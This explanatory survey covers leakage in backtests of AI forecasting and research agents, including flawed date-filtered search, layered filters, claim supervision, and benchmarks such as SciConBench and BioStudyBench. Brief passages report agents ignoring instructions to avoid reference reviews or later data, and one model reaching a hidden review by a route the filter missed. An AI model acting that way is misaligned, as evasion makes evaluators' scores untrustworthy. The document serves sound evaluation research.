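A date limit on web search suits tests of forecasting, where the held-out result is the outcome of an event and usually has a clear date. The evaluator only has to know when the answer became public, since no page written before then can state it, whereas writing a blocklist requires knowing where the answer appears. But search engines apply date limits unreliably, and many of the pages they return contain text newer than the limit allows.

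### Backtesting and the Brier score

In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions about past events, so the evaluator does not have to wait for the outcomes. Suppose a forecasting site opened a question in November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The evaluator sets the search cutoff to the day the question opened, so that the agent can read only what existed by then, and asks for a probability. Finland joined in April 2023, so the evaluator can score the forecast immediately.

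The usual measure is the squared penalty on the forecast's error, known as the Brier score. For a probability *p* and an outcome *o* (1 for yes, 0 for no),

Brier score = (p − o)²

An agent's overall score is its average penalty over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose an agent gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 90% to another that does not. Its penalties are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average about 0.31. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the agent did worse than that because of its mistaken 90% forecast.

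An agent can work out the answers to some backtest questions without searching, so restricting its searches doesn't help with these. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the evaluator could not yet have recorded a yes. For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

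### What date-limited searches returned

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date limits fail. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They ran the searches on Google and DuckDuckGo, using each engine's date filter to exclude anything after the question's opening date. They downloaded about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

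OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4 by how much its information from after the cutoff revealed about the outcome. About a third of the pages from each engine contained some such information. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each score.

| Most revealing page for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic, or worse | 98.5% | 98.2% |
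| A weak hint about the outcome, or worse | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major information about the outcome, or worse | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages were more likely to contain information from after the cutoff when the cutoff was older. The share was 46% to 48% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% to 28% for questions from 2025. Pages had had more time to change since the older cutoffs. Choosing recent questions therefore reduces the problem, but much of it remains.

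The figures for whole questions are less certain than they look because the model judged about 100 pages for each question. If it wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless pages as revealing the answer, about 39% of questions would have at least one wrongly marked page (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Two people checked 134 pages, which is too few to rule out an error rate that small. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because they would produce an average of about 1.3 marked pages per affected question, and the affected questions in a later experiment averaged 2.6. The model could also have missed leaks, since it was given only selected passages from long pages.

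That later experiment tested whether the leaks improved forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page marked as revealing the answer. The questions opened after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, so the same model could serve as the forecaster with little risk that it had learned the answers in training. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with only clean documents (about 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major information or the answer (about five per question). The paper's abstract gives the last score as 0.10.

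This effect is large, but it doesn't show how much leakage would distort an ordinary backtest, because the experiment used only questions with an answer-revealing page, and the forecaster in the leaky condition saw no clean pages. If 41% of a test's questions improved by this much and the rest did not improve, the overall score would fall from 0.242 to about 0.187. The real effect could be smaller, because an agent might overlook one revealing page among a hundred, or larger, because many of the other questions also had pages with major leaks.

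It is also odd that the forecaster still scored 0.129 when it read only pages that supposedly stated the answer. Some of those pages may not have stated it. The prompt may also have contributed, because it stated that the conditions for a yes had not yet been met and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. A model that relied on these statements might well have discounted a page that contradicted them.

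Reading 74 clean documents improved the score by only 0.002. An evaluator who compared this forecaster's scores with and without date-limited search could therefore have attributed the gain to its research skills, when almost all of it came from leaks.

### How later information gets through

When a date-limited search returns information from after its cutoff, the page has often been updated since it was first published. One question, which opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017, but its publishers had since added launches through 2023.

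A page can also leak the answer even when its main text has not changed. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article that contained nothing from after the cutoff. But the site displayed a list of related articles beside it, and one snippet described a launch in December 2023. Websites fill such lists automatically, and a program that downloads the page usually collects them along with the article.

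Sometimes the agent can infer the answer from what a page leaves out. Another question from 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which included no war. A content filter that looks only for statements of the outcome would let this page through. A filter that removes any page with information from after the cutoff would catch it.

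The last mechanism is a wrong date. For the NATO question, the search returned a page about candidates in the 2020 US election. The page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An evaluator who checked the date printed on the page instead of trusting the search engine would still have accepted it. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. They restricted the search to the months before the award, but one result, dated January 2024, prominently mentioned the prize.

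### Old pages in a new order

Even if every page were authentic and unchanged, the order of the results could reveal information from after the cutoff date. Google applies its current ranking to a search limited to 2019, and that ranking may reflect what people have come to find important since then.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, and one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have expected that result before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent asked to name, as of 2018, risks for the coming years would have received a useful hint from these results, even though all the pages were old.

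Paleka and colleagues present these cases as strong suspicions, because nobody can rerun the searches on Google as it was in 2018. If they are right, a content filter cannot solve the problem, because none of the pages contains anything to remove. They suggest using either a search method that only counts words or a ranking model trained before the cutoff, but warn that both may return much worse results.

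*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles for a cutoff of 1 July 2026, all in versions saved before that date. The first stage of its search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks a document higher when it contains the search terms often and when those terms are rare in the collection. All the counts come from documents before the cutoff, so later events cannot affect the ranking. The forecasting test BTF-2 also stores its pages, which protects them from later edits, but it orders results with a live Google search, so later events could affect the ranking.

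### Four layers of filtering

Evaluators who want to keep using live search have to add other safeguards to the date filter. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy combines four of them:

1. The search engine Brave excludes pages dated after the cutoff.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the remaining results and removes those whose text contains later information.
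3. Tools that fetch data, such as share prices or Wikipedia articles, return only values or versions from before the cutoff.
4. A blocklist covers pages where the outcome is likely to appear, such as the question's own page on a prediction market.

The fourth layer is necessary because the agent can open an address directly, bypassing the search engine's date filter. Murphy acknowledges a gap in the third layer, which is that some sources revise their past figures. A value listed for 2001 may therefore not be the one that was available in 2001. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for previous years. Many databases no longer show the original numbers.

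To check the second layer, Murphy had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judge 2,272 search results from one set of questions. It flagged 341 (15%) as leaks, all of which had passed Brave's date filter. Gemini had removed 320 of these, a recall of 94%, so the agent saw 21 flagged results among roughly 1,375 (1.5%).

In the same audit, the agent read about 18 results per question, so the few remaining leaks still affected 14 of the 76 questions on which it searched the web, or 18%. Gemini had also removed 577 results that Grok considered clean, so its precision was only 36% and the agent lost about 30% of its clean evidence. In another test, Gemini removed a harmless page about typical June weather in Dijon that happened to mention June 2025. Such removals may have made the agent's forecasts worse than those of someone who could read everything available at the time.

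Language models made both judgements, no human checked them, and Grok made mistakes too. It flagged a page on the conflict in Ethiopia because of a link whose title had a date three days after the cutoff, although the page itself contained no information from after the cutoff. The audit also doesn't measure how much the remaining leaks changed the forecasts.

Murphy found Brave's date filter fairly reliable, but *FutureSim* (2026) found problems with it and switched to stored news. Databases of research papers have more orderly records than the open web, but evaluators can still re-check the dates the databases return, as BioStudyBench does.

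### Testing search and supervision separately

Murphy's audit covers a complete system, so it cannot show what each part contributes to the forecasts. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) independently varied date-limited web search and supervision, which checks the claims in the model's reasoning for information from after the cutoff. The system with both is called TimeSPEC. It searches and drafts a forecast, splits the explanation into separate claims and checks the date of each. If any claim is too recent, it searches again and checks the new draft. It then writes the final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

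To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues ask how much of the reasoning behind a forecast depends on later information. They estimate each claim's influence with a Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the claims one at a time, records how much the prediction score changes when a given claim joins, and averages that change over all possible orders. The leaked share is then

leaked share = (total influence of the leaked claims) / (total influence of all claims)

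where every influence counts as positive. If an explanation has three claims with influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is from after the cutoff, the leaked share is 30%.

Three models (Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4) answered 2,769 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,942 resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could remember the outcomes. The other 827 resolved after the cutoffs, so search was the main way the answers could leak. The table gives the range across the three models, with the published accuracy figures converted to Brier scores.

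| Search | Supervision | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, newer questions | Brier score, older questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% | 0.132–0.195 |
| No | Yes | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.132–0.201 |
| Yes | No | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% | 0.122–0.158 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% | 0.126–0.161 |

The newer questions give the clearest evidence on search. Without search, almost none of the reasoning depended on later information. Date-limited search raised that share to 17–19%, and supervision lowered it to 3–4%. The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo also found that a date filter is not enough, although it used a different measure and different questions.

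Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts with little leakage require both search and supervision. Their results strongly support supervision whenever the agent can search, but the evidence for search comes largely from one model, Qwen. Adding search to the supervised models improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.201 to 0.161, but it improved Kimi's only from 0.132 to 0.126 and did not improve Claude's.

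The leakage figures probably make TimeSPEC look better than it is, because its supervisor classifies claims in much the same way as the measure that later scores them. The measure also covers only what the model writes, and a model could use a remembered outcome to adjust its forecast without saying so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks remembered information but cannot remove it from the model.

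Zhang and Stadie estimate how much memory leakage has improved a backtest score and correct for it. Their method relates a model's error to the time between each outcome and the training cutoff, and uses a measure such as the crowd's forecast to account for the difficulty of the questions. An evaluator could use this correction alongside search filters.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three smaller tests with Qwen to see how much supervision lowers accuracy. In one, the model ranked groups of five US stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what someone could have known on 1 December 2019, before anyone could have foreseen the pandemic. With search but no supervision, the model scored 0.724 on a scale where a random ranking averages 0.5, and 73% of its reasoning depended on later information. Under TimeSPEC, it scored 0.613 and that share fell to 12%. On 100 US Supreme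 Court cases, where most of the useful evidence predates the decision, supervision cut the share from 33% to 6% and lowered the score only from 0.835 to 0.818.

The paper interprets the drop on the stock test as a correction, which is hard to dispute for the pandemic period. This interpretation is less obvious for the third test, on basketball players' salaries, where the score fell from 0.889 to 0.695. Players' statistics and earlier contracts are legitimate evidence, and the supervisor may have removed some of it along with the leaks.

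### A date limit in the prompt

One test of research agents found that a date limit had almost no effect, although all the results above suggest that such limits matter a great deal. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks built from academic papers in ten fields. An agent receives a question based on a paper and writes a report. Evaluators then check which sources it found and whether the report agrees with a list of true-or-false statements about the paper. Because agents might benefit from papers published after the source paper, Guo and colleagues repeated the test on OpenAI's deep research agent with a date limit. Retrieval accuracy went from 25.18% to 25.27%, and accuracy on the statements from 59.94% to 59.41%. They conclude that leakage from later papers is negligible.

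The date limit was only an instruction in the prompt, however, so the search tool could still return papers of any date. Guo and colleagues report no check on whether the agent complied, and if it did not, the two conditions were effectively the same. Prompts may be unable to enforce a date limit. *TEMPO* (2026) presents a method of training models to respect a cutoff date. In its stock-ranking test, models that were only instructed to respect the cutoff still cited later closing prices.

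The retrieval score was unlikely to reveal a leak anyway. It averages two kinds of task. In tasks based on a research paper, the agent succeeds if it finds that paper, and an instruction to avoid later papers does not prevent this. The agent succeeded in 50% of these tasks in both conditions. In tasks based on a review, the score measures how much the agent's sources overlap with the review's bibliography, and it rose from 0.36% to 0.53%. The whole change of 0.09 percentage points in the average therefore comes from the review tasks, in which the agent found almost none of the right sources in either condition.

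Accuracy on the statements is more relevant. It changed little overall, but it fell by 4.1 points on research papers and rose by 3.0 on reviews. These shifts may be noise, because the figures without a date limit match those that Guo and colleagues give elsewhere for a subset of only 20 tasks.

Most importantly, the ADRA-Bank agent could read the source paper in both conditions. Finding that paper is part of the task, so later papers that repeat its findings add little. In Gumus's test, the source review was itself the leak, and removing it lowered scores sharply. The ADRA-Bank result suggests that asking an agent to avoid later papers makes little difference when it may read the original. It gives no reason to expect the same when the original is the held-out result and software enforces the limit.

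## SciConBench: filtering the open web around medical reviews

SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, combines a date limit with a blocklist and a content filter. A date limit alone would not keep a Cochrane review from an agent that searches the open web, because search engines often misdate pages. Unlike Gumus's agents, SciConBench's agents can search the whole web and open any page the filter allows.

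### Turning reviews into questions and answers

Jung and colleagues collected 9,531 Cochrane reviews on 1 January 2026. They excluded the 424 that Cochrane had withdrawn and turned each of the other 9,107 into one question. Monthly updates had raised the number of questions to 9,214 by October.

Most of these reviews are too old for a fair test, since a current model could have been trained on them. Of the eight systems in the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had the latest knowledge cutoff, the end of January 2025. The test set consists of the 268 reviews published after that. This selection relies on the cutoffs that developers state. Paleka and colleagues recommend using models' release dates as the stricter bound.

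Every Cochrane review lists its objectives, for example to assess the benefits and risks of drug treatment before surgery for uterine fibroids. A language model rewrites the objectives as a question, with instructions not to copy the original wording, so that searching for the question doesn't lead straight to the review. Two medical students checked 100 questions and judged 92% of them faithful to the objectives and 96% clear and answerable. One of the failures came from a review of stem cell injections for arthritic knees. Its authors also planned to keep their evidence up to date, and the model turned that plan into a second question about how to keep evidence current.

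The held-out result is the paragraph stating the reviewers' conclusions. To make the reference answer, GPT-5.1 splits this paragraph into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. A smaller model then adds any missing context and removes duplicates. The 268 reviews yield 2,820 reference facts, about 10.5 per review. The agent's answer goes through the same process, with an extra step that discards irrelevant statements. Two doctors checked 469 facts from reviews and agents' answers and judged 96% faithful to the original sentence. Some errors dropped hedges, such as turning a finding from "some studies" into a general association.

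### Scoring an answer fact by fact

Each answer gets two scores. Factual precision measures how much of the answer the review supports, and factual recall measures how much of the reviewers' conclusion the answer covers. These scores are separate from the filter's precision and recall.

factual precision = (supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all facts in the answer)

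factual recall = reference facts that the answer supports ÷ all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a review of a stroke treatment has eight reference facts, and an agent's answer contains 20 facts. The review supports ten of the agent's facts, contradicts two and does not mention the rest. The precision is 10/20 × (1 − 2/20) = 0.45. If the answer covers four of the eight reference facts, the recall is 0.50, and F1 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.47. Each published score is the average F1 over all the reviews, so it differs from the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

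The eight unmentioned facts in this example may all be true, but they still lower the score. The judge compares the answer only with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it gives no credit for correct evidence that appears in neither. This lowers the scores of long answers most. GPT-5.1 wrote about 50 facts per answer, roughly five times as many as the reviewers' conclusions contain.

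Doctors needed about six minutes to judge each fact, so Jung and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the judge. They tested it on 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, drawn from 13 answers. Two doctors gave the same label to 69% of the precision facts and 83% of the recall facts, and the model agreed with each doctor about as often, averaging 70% and 85%. On precision, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 between the doctors and 0.51 between doctor and model. On recall, the two values were 0.66 and 0.70. The model can therefore stand in for a doctor about as well as another doctor could, but doctors often disagree with each other about precision.

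A third doctor settled the disagreements, and the judge matched the final labels for 83% of the precision facts and 90% of the recall facts. These figures are probably a little high, because Jung and colleagues used the same facts to choose the best of 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each task.

One of the judge's common errors is treating two clinical terms as different when they mean nearly the same thing. In one case, both doctors accepted a statement about acute rhinosinusitis because the review covered the common cold and a closely related nasal infection, but the judge rejected it. An agent can therefore lose marks for a correct conclusion that is worded differently from the review's.

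Jung and colleagues estimated the highest score an answer could realistically reach by submitting the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews. These scored 0.95, so the process loses little when the wording is identical. An expert who independently reached the same conclusion would word it differently and probably score lower. The study has no human baseline, so it is unknown how much lower.

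### The filter's rules

The agents have three tools. One searches Google, one searches open-access papers and returns relevant passages, and one opens a web address and returns a summary of the page. The filter checks what each tool returns before the agent sees it. Jung and colleagues call this restricted condition a "clean room".

| Tool | Source rule | Wording rule | Date rule |
|---|---|---|---|
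| Google search | Removes results from Cochrane's review sites | Removes results whose title contains "cochrane" or matches the title of a Cochrane review | Removes results published after the review |
| Paper search | Same | Same | Same |
| Page browsing | None | Removes pages that contain "cochrane" or the title of the review under test | None |

The source rule blocks the review on Cochrane's own sites, and the title rule catches copies and index entries elsewhere. The date rule is meant to catch news stories and later papers that repeat the conclusion. It doesn't apply to browsing, so an agent that already has a page's address can open a page of any age that mentions neither Cochrane nor the review's title, which could include a news story about "a major new review".

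The search cutoff is the review's publication date, whereas Gumus used the earlier date on which the reviewers searched the literature. Reviewers studying cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, for example, searched in April 2025 and published at the end of October. An agent could therefore use six months of trials that the reviewers had not seen. If those trials led it to a better conclusion, it would lose marks for disagreeing with the review.

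The rule against the word "cochrane" is very broad. The insomnia reviewers searched Cochrane's register of clinical trials and used Cochrane's tool for assessing bias. Many reviewers with no connection to Cochrane do the same, and name these resources in their papers. As described, the browsing rule would remove such a paper even if it never mentioned the review under test.

Earlier versions of a review can reveal part of the answer. Cochrane's reviewers update their work, and an older version with a different title can sometimes get past the filter, as can papers that cite it. Jung and colleagues point out that experts who update a review also start from the previous version, so some access is realistic. But they cite research showing that most updates leave the conclusion unchanged, and in those cases the older version may reveal most of the answer. All four of Gumus's agents scored higher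 when an earlier version had reached the same conclusion. The SciConBench results do not separate new reviews from updates, so they can't show how much this leak contributes to the scores.

During testing, one model reached a reference review by a route that the filter did not cover, and Jung and colleagues closed it.

The researchers could not install the full filter on the two agents from Perplexity, which use the company's own search. Instead, they gave these agents a date limit and a blocklist of up to 20 entries per question. For the cheaper agent, they ran each question repeatedly and added any address that broke the filter's rules to the blocklist, until no new ones appeared or the list was full. For the other, they blocked the addresses that the filter had most often removed when other models answered the same question. Nothing checked the text of the pages that these two agents read.

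### Checking the filter on 150 outputs

To measure the filter's accuracy, Jung and colleagues took 50 outputs from each tool, 25 that the filter had removed and 25 that it had passed, and judged by hand whether each one leaked the answer. The counts in this table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Tool | Removed outputs that leaked | Passed outputs that leaked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
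| Google search | 23 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Paper search | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Page browsing | 22 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.880 | 0.957 |
| All three | 70 of 75 | 2 of 75 | 0.933 | 0.972 |

The filter caught every copy of a reference review in the sample. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of the review.

The recall of 0.972 probably overstates how well the filter works in use, because the filter had removed half of the outputs in the sample. In real runs it removes a much smaller share of the pages that agents open, such as 6.1% for OpenAI's o3-deep-research. At that rate it would remove 61 of 1,000 pages, and about 54 of those would be leaks if its precision is 0.88. If one in 25 of the remaining 939 pages also leaked, the agent would see about 38 leaking pages, and recall would be 54/(54 + 38), or about 59%. With the same precision and the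 same leak rate among kept pages, a sample split evenly between removed and kept pages would give a recall of about 96%.

This estimate depends on a single missed page. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of one in 25 is 0.1% to 20%, which would put recall between about 98% and 22%. Sampling more of the passed pages would be the easiest way to improve the check. At the one-in-25 rate, an agent that opens eight pages would see at least one leak on about a quarter of the questions, though an indirect leak may reveal only part of the conclusion.

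The precision figure avoids this problem because it covers only removed outputs, but it depends on what the checkers counted as harmless. The filter blocks all Cochrane reviews, including those on neighbouring questions, which an agent could legitimately use as evidence. Jung and colleagues do not specify whether they counted these neighbouring reviews as leaks. If they did, the filter removes more useful evidence than a precision of 0.933 suggests.

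### Scores with no tools, open search and filtered search

Three general models answered the questions in all three conditions. The other five systems are built around search, so they have no score without tools. The table gives the average F1. Perplexity's sonar-deep-research was tested on only 100 of the 268 reviews because of its cost. Some changes differ by 0.001 from the difference between the rounded scores.

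| System | No tools | Open | Restricted | Change from open to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 | −0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 | −0.085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 | −0.020 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 | −0.172 |
| sonar-deep-research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 | −0.115 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 | −0.113 |
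| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 | −0.170 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 | −0.030 |

All eight systems scored lower with the filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from open search and lost 0.085 of that when the filter was on. The experiment can reliably detect differences of about 0.037 or more, so the small drops for Gemini 3 Pro and DR Tulu could be due to chance.

Even in the open condition, with the filter off, the prompt told the agents not to rely on or use Cochrane reviews (DR Tulu's prompt only told it not to focus on them). Jung and colleagues observed that agents retrieved the reference review anyway. The filter would have affected an agent less if it obeyed the instruction, so the size of each drop in score partly reflects how well the system follows instructions. Without that instruction, the drops might have been larger. Hiding the reviews lowered scores more for Gumus's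 agents, although that study used a different scoring method.

The instruction may also help explain why the best open score, 0.508, is so far below the 0.95 for the reviewers' own words. Some open answers contradicted the review. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found that early surgery did not significantly improve survival or recovery. The Cochrane review had concluded that surgery may improve recovery and reduce deaths.

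GPT-5.1's F1 score was 0.032 lower with filtered search than with no tools, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Its factual recall rose from 0.382 to 0.408, so it covered slightly more of the reviewers' conclusions. Its precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294 because its answers grew from 47 to 53 facts and a larger share of those facts did not appear in the review's summary. Some of the extra facts may have been correct, so the lower score may not mean that searching made the answers worse.

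Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same trade-off more clearly. Filtered search raised its recall from 0.270 to 0.329 but lowered its precision from 0.464 to 0.350, leaving F1 almost unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would miss that Claude covered more of the answer.

### How much of the drop is leakage

Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the agents' performance with open search came from retrieving the review rather than synthesising evidence. But the filter also removes legitimate pages that mention Cochrane, so the loss of that evidence could explain part of the drop in performance.

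The validation figures suggest that the filter removes few harmless pages. For o3-deep-research, it blocked about half a page per question during browsing. If 12% of those pages were harmless, the agent lost one harmless page in about every 17 questions. The filter also affected about half of the agent's five Google searches per question. Even if it removed all ten results from each affected search, a precision of 0.92 implies a loss of about two harmless results out of 52. The agent also made more tool calls, which could partly make up for these losses. Its calls rose from 11.4 to 14.9 per question, and the filter left about 11.9 of them untouched. A drop of 0.170 is hard to explain by losses this small, unless the checkers counted many useful Cochrane reviews as leaks.

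The Perplexity agents provide some further evidence that the blocked pages were giving away answers. The filter's own rules determined what went on their blocklists, so some entries may have been harmless pages that mentioned Cochrane. But each list had at most 20 entries per question, which left nearly all of the older web open, and the date limit should not have blocked any study that the reviewers used. Sonar-reasoning-pro still had the largest drop of all, despite how narrow the restriction was. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that relies on a few top results could also do worse after losing legitimate ones.

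Jung and colleagues find further support in four open-weight models. The models that gained most from open search also lost most when the filter was on. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 0.298 with no tools, 0.469 with open search and 0.320 with the filter. With the filter, all four models scored within 0.022 of their no-tools scores. Leaks would explain this pattern, but so would a filter that removed all the useful evidence.

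Factual recall helps distinguish between these two explanations. With filtered search, GLM-5.2 covered 40% of the reviewers' conclusions on average, compared with 28% without tools. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other three open-weight models also had higher recall with filtered search than without search, while Gemini 3 Pro alone had lower recall. The filter evidently left some useful material available. Some of the improvement may come from leaks the filter missed, or from longer answers that happen to cover more.

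Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen agent logs and found failures of synthesis in 18. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, or gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only six logs showed failures in finding or choosing sources, such as preferring older studies to newer and better ones. At first glance, these results suggest that agents mostly fail with the evidence they have, and that missing evidence matters little.

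However, these failures explain why scores are low, not why they fall when the filter is on. In some of the logs, the agent had retrieved the reference review and still overstated its certainty, so that error cannot account for the drop in scores when the review is filtered out. Someone reading a log can also more easily notice evidence that the agent misused than a study that the filter removed before the agent saw it.

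Leakage probably explains most of the drop for o3-deep-research and the other systems whose scores fell by more than 0.1. The smaller drops could have other causes. A control run that filtered out the same number of harmless pages would give a firmer answer, but the study did not include one.

Another way to avoid losing evidence is to give the model the studies directly. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* introduces MedEvidence, which pairs findings from 100 medical reviews with the studies behind them and tests whether 25 models reach the same conclusions. The models don't need to search, so there is nothing to filter. But this doesn't test whether an agent can find the right studies itself, which SciConBench requires agents to do.

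### Newer models and newer reviews

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the best filtered score so far, 0.411 in the September 2026 results. The other six models in that round scored between 0.299 and 0.324, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. The models answered questions from 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, not from the original 268.

The original set would have been unsuitable for many recent models. All 268 reviews had appeared by 1 January 2026, and Claude Fable 5, for example, has a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2026. The newer set only partly solves the problem. It begins in July 2025, so a model with a cutoff in early 2026 could have learned the conclusions of reviews from the second half of 2025. Jung and colleagues do not list the cutoffs of these seven models or report their scores without tools, so remembered conclusions may have raised some of the results.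 They do warn of this for the four open-weight models they tested on the original set, whose developers have not published knowledge cutoffs.

GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over o3-deep-research's 0.337 could also reflect easier questions. With the filter on, one model, Kimi K3, scored 0.308 on 100 of the original reviews and 0.323 on the newer set, so the two sets are probably similar in difficulty. At least some of the lead therefore looks like real improvement.

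The project's live dashboard, SciConBench, makes it easier to choose reviews that a model cannot have memorised. It groups new reviews into monthly panels and closes each panel when the month ends, so an evaluator can use only the panels later than a model's cutoff. Each new model answers a fixed core set of questions and up to four of the latest panels. Three control models take the same tests, so if a panel is unusually easy, their scores should rise too. The core set helps compare models over time, but newer models are more likely to have memorised its answers. The dashboard scores only filtered runs, so it does not show how much each new model would gain from leaks.

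### Testing health tools as people use them

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use for health information: Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. They used no filter, and their prompt asked for the best and latest evidence without discouraging the use of Cochrane reviews. This setup is reasonable for auditing what users receive.

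OpenEvidence scored 0.522, slightly above o3-deep-research with open search. Google AI Overview scored 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. OpenEvidence's answers covered about half of the reference facts, and the two Google products covered about a third.

Jung and colleagues argue that because these products could access the reviews, their errors come from poor synthesis rather than missing information. That does not follow, because a product may not find a review it can access. The audit scored the final answers but did not report whether each product had read the review, so the low scores could mean that the products did not find the reviews or that they summarised them badly. In Gumus's test, reading the review was associated with far fewer failures.

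About half of OpenEvidence's answers (50.8%) contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, as did 56% of AI Overview's and 59% of AI Mode's. These figures depend heavily on answer length, since longer answers have more facts that could contradict the review. The judge marked only 3.0% of OpenEvidence's facts as contradictions, but each answer contained about 30 facts. DR Tulu with filtered search had the lowest share of answers with a contradiction, 44.8%. A higher share of its facts were contradictions (5.3%), but its answers were about half as long.

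The judge's mistakes matter more at such low rates. Jung and colleagues tested it against doctors' labels that included only 19 contradicted facts, too few to measure its error rate on contradictions precisely. If it wrongly marked one fact in a hundred as a contradiction, those errors would account for a third of OpenEvidence's 3.0%.

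## BioStudyBench: repeating new medical studies with date-limited tools

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tests whether an agent can produce a finding itself, rather than summarise what other researchers found, as in SciConBench. The agent is given the question behind a newly published medical study and has to answer it by analysing public data. The held-out result is the study's main finding, such as the share of employed Brazilians who work at night, or whether Americans with more magnesium in their blood are less likely to be depressed.

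The agent receives the question, the name of the data source and a form for its answers, but no data. It must download the raw files, read the codebooks that explain the variables, combine and recode the records, and choose a statistical method. It has 90 minutes and at most 300 turns. A program with fixed rules compares the completed form with the paper's results. If the finding is a number, the agent passes when its estimate falls inside the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent must match its direction and whether it was statistically significant.

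### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

Li and colleagues began with the 404,019 PubMed records that first became public between July and September 2026. They filtered out reviews, editorials and case reports, then used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to screen the rest in two passes. The first pass kept studies that only analysed existing data, since an agent cannot recruit patients or run a laboratory. The second kept studies that made one main claim a program could score and used data an outsider could obtain. This left 2,131 studies.

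A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, then tried to guess each finding from the question alone. It also reviewed each study as a possible task, with instructions to mark down those whose findings it had guessed. Only 35 studies remained. Li and colleagues dropped two on scientific grounds and eight because the data was not accessible, which left 25.

The review favoured conventional analyses. Its main criterion was whether two competent analysts with the same file would agree on the direction and significance of the result. It rejected findings about a subgroup, findings that depended on a machine-learning model, and studies that used restricted data such as individual records from UK Biobank. Of the final tasks, 13 require a number and 12 require a direction and significance. Eight use NHANES, a national survey that examines and interviews a sample of Americans.

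A study may appear as a preprint months before its journal date, early enough for a model to train on it. Li and colleagues therefore dated each paper by its earliest appearance, whether on a preprint server, on the journal's website or in print. This excluded 95 candidates. This rule would not exclude a study whose findings first circulated in another form, such as a conference talk.

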